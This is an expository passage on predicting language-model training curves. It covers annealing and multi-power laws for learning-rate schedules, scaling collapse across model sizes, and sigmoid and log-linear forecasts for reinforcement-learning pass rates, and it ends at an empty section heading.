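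A harder test concerned the shape of the cooldown. Hägele and colleagues had found that a learning rate that falls quickly at first and slowly later beats a cosine-shaped cooldown, whatever the cooldown's length. The annealing law predicted that this would hold for a cooldown lasting 10% of the run, but that the cosine shape would win if the cooldown lasted half the run. Tissue and colleagues trained models for 50,000 steps, and both predictions held.

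The law predicts that the best cooldown takes roughly 10% to 20% of the run, but this depends on λ. Lowering λ from 0.999 to 0.99 makes the predicted best cooldown shorter and changes which shape is best. Tissue and colleagues recommend trying several values of λ for each new set-up.

### What the multi-power law corrects

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, looked more closely at the effect of a single reduction. They trained a model at a learning rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, then abruptly dropped the rate to 0.00009. A second run stayed at 0.0003. They compared the two losses at points where the runs had the same sum of learning rates, so that the difference would reflect only the reduction.

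The advantage of the lower rate grew quickly at first and then slowly. An exponential curve fitted to it levelled off at 0.079 and missed the slow late growth, while a power-law curve fitted better and had a limit of 0.13. The annealing law builds in the exponential, since 1 − λ^n approaches 1 exponentially. Further experiments varied both rates. The eventual advantage was roughly proportional to the size of the reduction, and the speed at which it arrived depended mostly on the new rate. In a schedule with nine stages, each reduction behaved much as it would have alone, so Luo and colleagues added the effects together:

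L(t) = L0 + A (S1(t) + S_W)^(−α) − B Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k) G(η_k^(−γ) S_k(t))

G(x) = 1 − (1 + cx)^(−β)

S_W is the sum of learning rates during warmup, and S_k(t) is the sum from step k to step t. Each reduction in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by B times the size of the reduction. G rises from 0 to 1 and gives the fraction of that effect reached so far. G depends on the learning rates after the reduction, not on the number of steps, so it stops rising once the learning rate reaches zero. In the annealing law, S2 keeps growing even when the learning rate is zero. Adding a seventh step with a learning rate of 0 to the six-step example would raise S2 from 1.25 to 1.625 and lower the predicted loss, even though the parameters would not change.

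The price is more parameters. The multi-power law has seven to fit, compared with four plus a hand-set λ for the annealing law.

### Why quadratic losses give this form

Luo and colleagues also derived a close relative of their law for a loss shaped like a bowl. A quadratic loss has a fixed curvature h_i in each direction i, and training starts at distance d_i from the bottom. Each update follows the slope, plus random noise with variance σ_i² in that direction. If the learning rates are small, the expected loss at step t is approximately the sum over all directions of three terms:

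- ½ h_i d_i² e^(−2 h_i S1), what remains of the starting distance
- ¼ σ_i² η_0 (1 − e^(−2 h_i S1)), the extra loss from noise at the peak rate η_0
- −¼ σ_i² Σ_k (η_(k−1) − η_k)(1 − e^(−2 h_i S_k)), the noise that each reduction removes

Each direction settles exponentially, but steep directions settle much sooner than shallow ones. If the curvatures follow a power law over many scales, and the noise and starting distances vary similarly with curvature, the sums of these exponentials are approximately power laws. The remaining distance gives the term in S1, and the removal of noise gives the terms for the reductions. Freeze-thaw optimization used the same effect by mixing exponentials with different decay rates.

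The derivation doesn't produce the factor η_k^(−γ), which improved the fit on real models. Luo and colleagues suspect that changing the learning rate also changes the curvature a real network encounters, which can't happen on a bowl-shaped loss surface with constant curvature.

Related theory supports the general form. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives a formula for the whole loss curve in kernel regression, a simpler learning method that is easier to analyse. The formula matched averages over 1,000 runs under cosine, WSD-like and cyclic schedules. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), which studies why normalized loss curves of different model sizes coincide, also splits the loss into a part that depends on the sum of learning rates and a part due to noise. Its model closely matched the loss curves of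 transformers trained on small images.

### Errors outside the fitted schedules

Luo and colleagues fitted their law to three runs per model size: a constant and a cosine run of 24,000 steps, and a 16,000-step run with one sudden reduction in learning rate. They tested it on six others: a constant and a cosine run three times as long, two WSD runs with different decay shapes, and two runs with sudden reductions of other sizes. They also fitted the annealing law, choosing from five values of λ the one that best matched the fitted runs.

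| Parameters | Annealing law: mean error | Multi-power law: mean error | Annealing law: worst error | Multi-power law: worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.47% | 0.40% |
| 100 million | 0.22% | 0.13% | 0.94% | 0.58% |
| 400 million | 0.25% | 0.19% | 1.00% | 0.70% |

The multi-power law was better at every size, but only modestly. When simplified versions were fitted on the 25-million-parameter model, a power law in the sum of learning rates alone missed the loss by 0.038 on average. Subtracting a term proportional to the total fall in the rate cut this error to 0.0077. The annealing law reached 0.0047 and the multi-power law 0.0039. Most of the gain therefore comes from including the fall in the rate at all, and much less from modelling exactly how its effect builds up. Some error is unavoidable, because repeating a run with a different random seed changed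 the final loss by about 0.001.

Fitting whole loss curves instead of only final losses also saves compute. Luo and colleagues forecast the final loss of a 400-million-parameter model after a 128,000-step cosine run in two ways. An ordinary scaling curve, fitted to the final losses of six shorter cosine runs, had an error of 0.024. The multi-power law, fitted to one constant and one cosine run of 24,000 steps, had an error of 0.007 and needed about a fifth as much training.

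### Searching for the best schedule

A law that predicts the loss for any learning rate schedule can also be used to choose a schedule. Luo and colleagues searched for the schedule with the lowest predicted final loss, requiring only that the learning rate never rise after warmup. This is a hard test of the law, because the search favors schedules whose final loss the law underestimates.

The multi-power law gave a schedule much like WSD, although none of the runs it was fitted to had used WSD. The learning rate stays at its peak and then falls to less than a twentieth of that value, roughly in proportion to (1 − τ)^1.5, where τ runs from 0 to 1 over the cooldown. In real training, the schedule reached a loss more than 0.02 lower than the cosine schedule did, a difference several times the law's typical error. At 400 million parameters, it also beat two WSD schedules whose cooldown lengths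 Luo and colleagues had tuned. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with the schedule found for it averaged about one percentage point higher on six language tasks than one trained with the cosine schedule.

The annealing law fails this test. Lowering the rate by one unit with n steps left reduces S1 by n units and increases S2 by (1 − λ^n)/(1 − λ) units. Both amounts depend only on n, so there is one best time to lower the rate, and the schedule with the lowest predicted loss makes the whole reduction then. Luo and colleagues proved that this schedule stays at the peak rate and then drops, usually to zero, within at most two steps.

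With the constants from the 20,000-step example, the drop comes about 2,500 steps before the end. The law then forecasts that the loss will fall from 2.843 to 2.768 at a learning rate of zero, even though the model can't change at that rate. Tissue and colleagues had noticed this defect and tried multiplying each m_i by a small power of the learning rate. The fitted power was almost zero, so they left the correction out. Their runs probably spent too little time near a rate of zero for it to matter. The annealing law can therefore be an unsafe guide to new schedules even when it is accurate for ordinary ones.

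### Larger models, higher rates and other optimizers

Both laws need new fitted runs when the set-up changes. The multi-power law's coefficients depend on the batch size, and its accuracy falls at higher peak learning rates even after refitting. On the 25-million-parameter model, it explained 99.75% of the variation in loss at a peak rate of 0.0003 and 99.40% at 0.0006. Luo and colleagues also saw small but visible deviations from the predicted loss in their longest runs. They list possible reasons, including that the law leaves out how the rate varies during warmup and treats the effect of a rate reduction as independent of the rates before it.

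Model size changes the cooldown term too. The coefficients that Luo and colleagues fitted imply that lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00003 would eventually reduce the loss by 0.12 for a model with 25 million parameters and by 0.17 for one with 400 million. Tissue and colleagues allow for this by multiplying S2 by a power of the parameter count, and they used the extended law to forecast the loss curve of a 1.2-billion-parameter model from the curves of smaller ones. The largest models in either paper's forecasting tests had between 1 and 2 billion parameters. A company planning a much larger run would be relying on the laws well beyond the sizes at which these papers tested them.

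Both papers trained their models with AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. With other optimizers, the planned learning rate may be the wrong input. *Puro-2B* (2026) adapts the multi-power law to Muon, a newer optimizer that rescales updates to whole weight matrices. The law's input can be either the planned rate or an effective rate, which reflects how strongly the updates change a chosen group of weights. The effective rate fell steeply early in an ordinary Muon run but declined linearly in modified versions. A law based on the planned rate makes the same prediction for two runs with the same planned schedule, even if their effective rates differ.

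Neither law accounts for changes in batch size during a run. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) argues that changing either the learning-rate or batch-size schedule can affect both progress and accumulated noise. It also argues that an apparent power law may end once training has used up a finite range of slowly learned directions. In the bowl, this happens when even the shallowest directions have settled. A curve fitted to earlier steps would not predict this change.

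### Using mid-run checkpoints in a scaling curve

Mid-run checkpoints improved the fits of Choshen and colleagues, but if the cooldown matters this much, they should have made the fits worse. The collection covers more than 40 model families, each with models of different sizes but the same general design. For each family, Choshen and colleagues set aside the largest models, fitted the Hoffmann law to the others and measured its relative error on the largest. They varied the number and size of the fitted models and the part of each run they used.

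For some families, including OPT and Pythia, the error exceeded 15% when the fit used all checkpoints and fell to between 4% and 10% when it left out those from the first 10 billion tokens. Choshen and colleagues found that about the first third of a model's own run was generally enough to estimate its final loss. Their baseline, which assumed that the largest model would do no better than the best smaller one, had an average error of 18%.

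These results don't show that the cooldown is harmless. Choshen and colleagues assumed the schedule's effect was negligible and suggest that future formulas include it. Their test doesn't isolate the cooldown, because by their formula the targets include both the final loss and every checkpoint after the first 30% of training.

The precision they aimed for matters more. The best error they typically obtained was 4%. They consider this good enough because they found no widely adopted change to model design that was based on a smaller difference, and because random seeds alone can change the loss by up to 3.5%. In the 20,000-step example, ignoring the cooldown causes an error of 1.8%. That bias can go unnoticed within a 4% error, and the many extra readings can easily steady the fit enough to make up for it. But it is far too large for a forecast meant to be accurate to 0.2%.

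Published scaling curves are often hard to judge on this point because, as Li and colleagues found, only 29 of the 51 papers in their survey report how they used mid-run checkpoints. Comparing two schedules, or designs that differ by 1%, requires either a scaling law that includes the learning rate or a short cooldown branch from each checkpoint.

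## Taking the curve shape from smaller models

Laws with explicit learning-rate terms need a formula for how the schedule changes the loss. A forecaster can do without the formula by training a small model on the same schedule, using its measured loss curve as the shape for a larger run, and fitting only the scale. This method requires the loss curves of large and small models to match after rescaling, which they do under certain conditions.

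### Dividing by the end of the run

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescale each learning curve by its own endpoint. They count training as x, the fraction of the run completed. Then they subtract a floor from the loss and divide by what is left at the end:

ℓ(x) = (L(x) − L0) / (L(1) − L0)

Here L(x) is the loss at fraction x, and L0 is the floor of a scaling curve fitted to the final losses of all the models. The normalized loss ℓ is the gap between L(x) and L0 divided by the gap at the end of the run, so every run ends at ℓ = 1. Qiu and colleagues use the term "collapse" for cases where the normalized curves of different model sizes coincide.

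They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters to predict either the next pixel in small greyscale images or the next character in records of chess games. In the main experiments, the models differed only in width. Each trained for its compute-optimal length, meaning that no other split of the same compute between parameters and tokens would have given a lower loss. They set learning rates and starting weights using μP, which adjusts both for a network's width so that settings tuned on a narrow network also suit a wide one.

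Two quantities show how closely the curves agree:

- Δ(x), the collapse deviation, is the standard deviation of ℓ(x) across model sizes and random seeds, divided by its mean.
- σ(x), the seed noise, is the standard deviation of the gap L(x) − L0 across seeds for one model size, divided by its mean.

The seed sets the starting weights and, in the image experiments, the order of the data. At a constant learning rate, Δ was about as large as σ for most of the run, so model size added little to the differences that seeds produced. When the learning rate decayed to zero, Δ fell below σ, which Qiu and colleagues call supercollapse. In some cases it stayed below σ for the whole second half of the run.

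Normalized curves from different models can differ less than repeated runs of one model because the normalization divides each run by its own final gap. If a seed makes a run's gap 1% too large from the midpoint on, the division removes that 1%. The only noise left is what arises between x and the end of the run, and a falling learning rate reduces it.

A forecaster can estimate the final gap by dividing the gap at x by the average normalized loss at x. The relative error of this estimate is typically Δ(x), if the floor is right and the new run behaves like the earlier ones. For example, if Δ(x) is 1% and the final gap is 0.40, the forecast of the final loss would be off by about 0.004.

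### Why model size cancels

Qiu and colleagues explain collapse at a constant learning rate with a formula much like the Hoffmann law:

L = L0 + t^(−m) + p^(−n)

Here t is the number of tokens and p is the number of parameters, in units that make both coefficients 1. The formula fits the image curves well and the chess curves less well.

Compute is 6tp, so with a fixed budget a larger model gets fewer tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to p to zero gives the best division:

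m t^(−m) = n p^(−n)

With r = n/m, the compute-optimal length t* therefore satisfies t*^(−m) = r p^(−n). At fraction x of that run, the model has processed x t* tokens, and the training term is r x^(−m) p^(−n). The normalized loss is then

ℓ(x) = (r x^(−m) p^(−n) + p^(−n)) / (r p^(−n) + p^(−n)) = (r x^(−m) + 1) / (r + 1)

Every term contains p^(−n), so model size drops out.

This derivation requires a constant learning rate and compute-optimal training lengths. Training every model for the same multiple of its optimal length also works, because that only changes r. If training lengths grow faster than the optimum, larger models make more of their progress early and their normalized curves lie lower. Qiu and colleagues produced this effect on the chess task by making training length grow as the 1.2 power of model size instead of the 1.02 power. The final losses got only slightly worse, but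 the normalized curves separated clearly. In a simpler network, using one learning rate for all widths instead of setting it by the μP rules also separated the curves, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical.

When the learning rate decays, the loss no longer follows the formula. Qiu and colleagues extend the argument by approximating the noise in the updates, at any given fraction of the run, as proportional to the gap by the same ratio for every model size. Their measurements roughly support this. Under this approximation, a schedule multiplies the gap at each x by a factor that does not depend on model size, so the curves change shape but still coincide.

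### A forecast from a quarter of the run

If r = 1 and m = 0.5, then at a quarter of the run x^(−m) is 2 and the normalized loss is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. Suppose a large model has a loss of 2.60 at that point and the floor is 2.00. Its gap is 0.60, so the final gap should be 0.60/1.5 = 0.40 and the final loss 2.40.

One reading is enough here because the shape and the floor come from the smaller models. But the floor is estimated from a scaling curve and may be wrong. If it is really 1.90 and the normalized loss is still 1.5, the loss is 0.70 above the floor a quarter of the way through the run and 0.47 above it at the end, so the run ends at 2.37. The forecast is off by a third of the error in the floor. This fraction is smaller if the reading is taken later in the run, when the normalized loss is closer to 1.

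### Three settings that have to match

The models in these experiments were small, and Qiu and colleagues trained them without weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. They asked for tests on larger models with more realistic settings. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, provided them at the chip company Cerebras. They analysed about 600 learning curves from language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, varying width, depth, batch size and weight decay. Curves from different sizes coincided when three things matched:

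- the number of training tokens per parameter
- the optimizer's timescale
- the learning-rate schedule, as a function of the fraction completed

The timescale comes from weight decay. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, AdamW shrinks each parameter by a fraction ηλ per step, so the effect of old updates fades. The parameters are in effect a running average of the updates from about the last 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the total number of steps T gives the timescale as a fraction of the run:

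τ = 1/(ηλT)

At τ = 0.1, the average covers about a tenth of the run. Bergsma and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay and batch size separately on a 610-million-parameter model. Runs with the same τ had very similar curves, whichever setting they changed. When the learning rate fell linearly to zero, runs with a small τ made more of their improvement near the end.

The effect of tokens per parameter follows from the same power laws as before. Bergsma and colleagues assume that the exponents for data and model size are equal, which makes one ratio optimal for every model size. If a run uses v times that ratio, the constant-rate curve is

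ℓ(x) = (1 + v^(−a) x^(−a)) / (1 + v^(−a))

With their exponent of 0.35 and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, a run at 234 tokens per parameter makes more of its progress early than a run at the optimum. Its normalized loss a quarter of the way through is 1.19, compared with 1.31 for the run at the optimum.

Meta's Llama 2 models do not meet these conditions. The 7 and 13 billion parameter versions both trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the smaller model saw about 290 tokens per parameter and the larger about 150. The timescale also varies within the family, and the normalized curves do not coincide.

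Bergsma and colleagues designed their own family, Celerity, to meet them. It has five sizes from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters, each trained at 20, 80 and 234 tokens per parameter. Models trained at the same number of tokens per parameter share the timescale expected to give the lowest loss. Earlier work by members of the same research group had found that the best timescale depends only on tokens per parameter, so models tuned this way match automatically. The curves agreed closely at 80 tokens per parameter. At 20 they differed slightly near the start, probably because warmup took up different fractions of the runs.

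Collapse can't prove that a family of models is well tuned, although Bergsma and colleagues call it a signature of compute-efficient training. Models that share the same poor timescale should also have curves that coincide, and Celerity's curves coincide at 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual compute-optimal ratio.

In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) independently tested for collapse in image generators. They trained models with 60, 120 and 250 million parameters at a constant learning rate, using four seeds for each size. After the first 15% of training, Δ stayed at or below σ. They conclude that the models are compute-optimal or nearly so, but training each model for the same multiple of its optimal length would also produce collapse. The models' loss also varies a lot from batch to batch, which could hide small differences between sizes. The test does show that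 collapse also occurs in models that don't predict the next item in a sequence.

### A fault that began at 60% of the run

A reference curve can also show when a run has gone wrong. The final loss is unknown during training, so Bergsma and colleagues estimate it by choosing the value that best aligns the new curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of the run. They then watch the difference between the two curves.

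The first attempt to train the 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model, at 234 tokens per parameter, had a numerical fault. The smoothed loss rose visibly only after 90% of training, but the run had started to drift from the 500-million-parameter model's curve at about 60%.

That date helped them find the cause. The drift began when the job restarted on a different allocation of machines, so they didn't need to look for repeated data late in the run. By comparing trials at different batch sizes with the reference, they traced the fault to the code that computed the loss, which gave wrong results only when it processed certain numbers of examples at once. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the drift, the run followed the reference closely.

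One fault in one run is not enough to estimate how often the method would raise a false alarm. Runs can also deviate from the reference for other reasons. At 234 tokens per parameter, the larger Celerity models drifted below the reference late in training because their training loss improved more than expected, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections. Checking both losses helps to distinguish this case from a fault that affects the model itself.

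### Choosing settings after 10% to 30% of training

Early stopping works better when the forecaster knows how much each trial has left to improve. For each large trial, Bergsma and colleagues train a small model with the same values of the three matched quantities. They then run the large trials partway, align each partial curve with the curve of its small counterpart to forecast the final loss, and continue the trial with the lowest forecast.

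To avoid training a new small model for every combination, they also fitted a formula for the normalized curve:

ℓ(x) ∝ x^(−0.05) + b η(x)^q

Here η(x) is the learning rate as a fraction of its peak. The coefficient b is a power law in the timescale, and the exponent q is a power law in tokens per parameter. Small added constants, left out here, keep the formula stable at the start and end of the run. Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula to 112 curves from 111-million-parameter models and tested it on larger models.

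| Parameters | Curves | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 111 million (used for the fit) | 112 | 1.37% |
| 266 million | 40 | 0.75% |
| 610 million | 102 | 1.07% |
| 1.7 billion | 21 | 0.66% |
| 3.3 billion | 7 | 0.54% |

The errors cover the last 80% of each run. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that the larger models did better because their curves were smoother and included fewer extreme settings. Letting b and q vary reduced the error a great deal. With both fixed, the error at 610 million parameters was 3.03%. The errors with b and q varying are larger than the multi-power law's, but that law needed several complete runs at each model size.

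In a search over weight decay, forecasts made after 30% of training at 1.7 billion parameters, and after 10% at 3.3 billion, were enough to pick a setting almost as good as the best. With five settings to try, stopping all of them at 30% and finishing only the one with the best forecast takes as much compute as 2.2 full runs instead of 5, and stopping at 10% takes as much as 1.4. Training the small models adds little compute, since a model with a tenth of the parameters needs about a hundredth of the compute at the same number of tokens per parameter.

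Picking the trial with the lowest current loss was less reliable. It worked early in the search at 3.3 billion parameters but failed at 1.7 billion. Trials with different timescales have differently shaped curves, which can cross, as they did in a batch-size search with fixed weight decay. When Bergsma and colleagues adjusted the weight decay to keep the timescale constant, the curves stayed in the same order throughout, and a quarter of the run was enough to find the best batch size.

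In three of four searches, forecasting the final loss gave much smaller errors than using the current loss. The exception was the search on a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a very large batch size. The loss was noisy for the first 60% of training, which made the partial curves hard to align.

### Subtracting the floor or nothing

Qiu and colleagues subtract the estimated floor from the loss, and found that the curves did not collapse when the offset was far from that floor. Bergsma and colleagues divide the raw loss by its final value without subtracting an offset, which consistently gave them the best agreement. They do not know why, and their derivation, like the earlier one, applies to the loss above the floor rather than to the raw loss.

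The choice changes the forecast in the invented example, which now also includes a small model. The small model's loss is 2.90 a quarter of the way through its run and 2.60 at the end. With the true floor of 2.00, its gap falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the expected ratio of 1.5. The large model is again at 2.60 after a quarter of its run and will end at 2.40.

| Offset used for both models | Small model's normalized loss at a quarter | Forecast for the large model |
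|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| 1.90 | 1.43 | 2.39 |
| 0 | 1.12 | 2.33 |

Using the same slightly wrong floor for both models cancels most of the error. Subtracting no floor makes the forecast 0.07 too low, because less of the large model's loss is above the floor, where it can still shrink. Real curves may not follow the formula this closely, so the result does not contradict the Cerebras measurements. A forecaster should therefore test the offset on finished runs and use the same one for the reference and the new run.

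*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reports that subtracting each model's own floor, instead of a shared one, makes the loss curves of the Pythia language models coincide. A new model's floor is unknown, so the forecaster has to estimate it from the prefix.

### When the reference does not match

A mismatch usually pushes the forecast in a predictable direction.

| Mismatch | Forecast of the final loss |
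|---|---|
| The large run has more tokens per parameter than the reference | Too low |
| The large run has a cooldown and the reference does not | Too high |
| The large run has a shorter timescale, and both learning rates decay to zero | Too high |
| The estimated floor is too high | Too high |

Using the curve for 20 tokens per parameter to forecast a run at 234, for example, gives a normalized loss of 1.31 instead of 1.19. If the run's loss is 2.60 and its floor is 2.00, the forecast becomes 2.46 instead of 2.51. The two curves also have different slopes, so aligning them over a long stretch can reveal the mismatch.

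A missing cooldown is harder to notice, because the large run can match a constant-rate reference perfectly until its cooldown begins.

Loss spikes can also move a run away from the reference, briefly or for a long time. A forecast made during a spike will be too high if the run later recovers. Changes in the training data cause a similar problem. Many developers switch to a different mix of text late in a run, and a small model trained without that switch can't be used to predict its effect. Bergsma and colleagues tested collapse only on models of up to 3.9 billion parameters, trained with AdamW for a single pass through an unchanging mix of data.

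## Predicting reinforcement learning runs with a sigmoid

After pretraining, developers train many language models further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. Training then makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The loss laws do not carry over directly, because the quantity to forecast is a score that rises towards a limit and because the model produces its own training data. The data it trains on late in a run therefore depends on what it learned earlier.

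The usual score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that the checker accepts. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of running one graphics processor) to study how the pass rate grows with compute. Every 100 steps, they measured it on 1,000 mathematics problems held out of training, with 16 attempts at each.

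In training, too, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt is weighted by how far its score is above or below the average for that problem. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the problem contributes nothing. Progress can therefore be slow when the model rarely succeeds and again when it nearly always does, which is a rough reason to expect an S-shaped curve.

### The curve and its fit

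Khatri and colleagues use the sigmoid in the logarithm of compute, with the ceiling Rmax written as A and the steepness b as B:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is again the starting score and Cmid the compute at half the total gain. A must lie between 0 and 1, and B must be positive. The role of B is easiest to see after rearranging the formula:

(R − R0) / (A − R) = (C/Cmid)^B

The left side is the gain so far divided by the gain still to come. Each doubling of compute multiplies this ratio by 2^B, which is about 3.2 when B is 1.7. A run with this B has made 76% of its total gain at twice Cmid and 91% at four times Cmid.

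The pass rate rises quickly and almost in a straight line during the first pass through the training problems, so the fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours. Searching for A, B and Cmid all at once proved difficult, so the fitting program tries 71 ceilings from 0.450 to 0.800 and 100 midpoints from 100 to 40,000 GPU-hours, finds the best B for each of the 7,100 pairs, and keeps the best least-squares fit. The grid also constrains the fit, because the ceiling cannot exceed 0.8.

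### Two long forecasts

After comparing many training techniques, Khatri and colleagues combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL and used it for two long runs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and forecast the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they used the first 16,000 GPU-hours to forecast up to 45,000. In plots of both runs, the later pass rates lie close to the forecast curve. Forecasts from half the planned compute also held for runs with longer answers, larger batches, or training data that combined mathematics and code.

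The 8-billion-parameter run shows how much the choice of curve family matters. The alternative to the sigmoid was a power law with a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, where D is a constant.

| Part of the run used for the fit (GPU-hours) | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.00 | 0.645 |
| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The real curve levelled off near 0.65. The power-law fit gave the right ceiling only when it used just late readings, such as those from 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours.

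Far above Cmid the two formulas are almost the same, so the difference comes from the earlier readings. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, a power law flattens from the start, while a sigmoid gets steeper until Cmid and then flattens. If the prefix includes a stretch that gets steeper, a power law fits it best by being almost straight, which requires a small exponent and a high ceiling. Removing the readings below 5,000 GPU-hours removes part of that stretch and lowers the power law's ceiling from 1.00 to 0.74.

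A power law with a small exponent approaches its ceiling very slowly, so a ceiling of 1.00 does not mean the curve predicts 1.00 at 100,000 GPU-hours. The power law and sigmoid forecasts for the end of the run would differ by much less than their ceilings do. The sigmoid's ceiling of 0.645 is well inside the range its grid permits, so the narrower grid doesn't explain the sigmoid's advantage.

### How much was left to predict

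The fitted parameters also show how demanding these tests were. One published set of parameters has the same A and B as the fit to the long 8-billion-parameter run, and a Cmid of 10,909 GPU-hours. The shares and rises in the next table are calculated from the published parameters; Khatri and colleagues do not report them.

| Run | End of prefix (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain made | Forecast point (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain made | Largest possible rise in between |
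|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, large batches | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% | 3.1 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% | 5.7 points |
| 8 billion parameters, standard batches | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% | 4.3 points |

The last column assumes a starting pass rate of zero. A higher start would make both the total gain and the rise smaller. If the fitted curve is right, a last-value forecast, which repeats the final reading of the prefix, would have missed the pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours by at most about three percentage points. The sigmoid's success shows that the run stayed stable and kept levelling off as expected, but it provides little evidence about forecasts made when most of the gain is still to come.

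*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports a similarly mild test. Removing the last 10%, 20% or 30% of the readings left its sigmoid fits stable, and dropping a random half of them gave ceilings with a standard deviation of only 1.1%. The paper still presents the fitted curves as an additional way to compare algorithms, not a replacement for long runs.

Choosing between recipes early on is harder, and it is the main use Khatri and colleagues intend for the fits. For example, with standard batches of 768 attempts, the fitted ceiling is 0.610 and Cmid is 2,542 GPU-hours. With batches of 2,048, the ceiling is 0.645 and Cmid is 10,909. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 90% of its gain and the large-batch run 37%, so the standard run is well ahead. If both fits hold, the curves cross before 60,000 GPU-hours, and at 100,000 the large-batch run is ahead by two to three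 points.

A forecast made at 8,000 GPU-hours would have to predict the crossing from the early part of the large-batch run, before the sigmoid's midpoint, when the ceiling is still hard to estimate. The published forecast for that run used readings up to 50,000 GPU-hours, by which time the crossing was near or already past.

### Repeated runs and failed runs

To see how much the fitted ceiling varies by chance, Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times with the same settings. The ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction, and they adopted an error margin of 0.02. Changing which part of the long run they fitted had a smaller effect. The whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655, and its first half gave 0.645.

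The margin helps separate changes that raise the ceiling from changes that only speed up the approach to it. In an early version of the recipe, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far outside the margin. Reversing one choice at a time in the finished recipe gave ceilings within 0.02 of each other, so by then most choices affected only the speed. The margin is rough because it comes from only three runs. It also covers a single recipe and assumes that a sigmoid is the right kind of curve.

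Some recipes did not follow a sigmoid for long. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its R1 model, became unstable after about 6,000. Khatri and colleagues link these failures to answers that ran past the length limit. When such answers made up 10% to 15% of the attempts, performance typically fell and did not recover without intervention. In stable ScaleRL runs of the 8-billion-parameter model with standard batches, fewer than 5% of answers ran past the limit for more than 90% of training. Some runs with another training method, GSPO, collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter models but not for Scout.

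A sigmoid with a ceiling above its starting point never falls, so it cannot forecast a collapse. Its forecasts depend on the run staying stable. The share of overlong answers is a better warning of instability than the pass rate curve. The good results come from a recipe chosen partly for its stability, so they don't show how often a new recipe will follow its forecast.

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has the same limit. It fits sigmoids to an average of 71% of each run's readings and checks them on the rest. For runs too unstable to fit, it takes the ceiling to be the highest score reached within the compute budget or before the collapse. That score has already been observed, so it can't serve as a forecast.

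### Straight lines for short runs

Few research groups can use 50,000 GPU-hours on a prefix, but a much shorter prefix may not be enough to determine the ceiling. Two invented runs illustrate why. Both start at a pass rate of 0.20 and have B = 1.7.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling 0.60, Cmid 10,000 | Ceiling 1.00, Cmid 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.224 | 0.225 |
| 5,000 | 0.294 | 0.307 |
| 100,000 | 0.592 | 0.969 |

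The runs are about one point apart after 5,000 GPU-hours and 38 points apart by 100,000. A slightly different B would make the gap at 5,000 even smaller.

For this reason, several groups now use a log-linear law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score:

R(C) = Rref + S log10(C/Cref)

Rref is the score at a chosen reference compute Cref, and S is the gain for each tenfold increase in compute. The law has two parameters to fit and no ceiling. Meta reports that its Muse Spark model's performance on the training problems grew log-linearly with training steps. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed its reinforcement learning system for "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) studies such scaling in mathematics.

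Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, derive the straight line from the sigmoid. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, and the slope of the sigmoid against log10 C is

S = B ln(10) (R − R0)(A − R) / (A − R0)

The slope is zero at R0 and at A, and largest halfway between them. With B at 1.7 and a total gain of 40 points, the slope is 39 points per tenfold increase at the midpoint but 14 once the run has made 90% of its gain. A measured slope therefore depends on which part of the curve the prefix covers. Two runs of the same recipe can have different slopes if one started from a stronger model.

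How far the line stays accurate depends on the same thing. In this example, a line that touches the sigmoid at the midpoint is only 1.2 points too high after one doubling of compute, but after two doublings it is 7 points too high and has passed the ceiling. A forecast over a single doubling is therefore a weak test of which law is right. A log-linear law must also fail eventually because it has no ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that in the game Craftax, even the compute-optimal frontier, the best performance at each compute budget, does not follow one log-linear law throughout training.

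### Forecasts from the pretrained model

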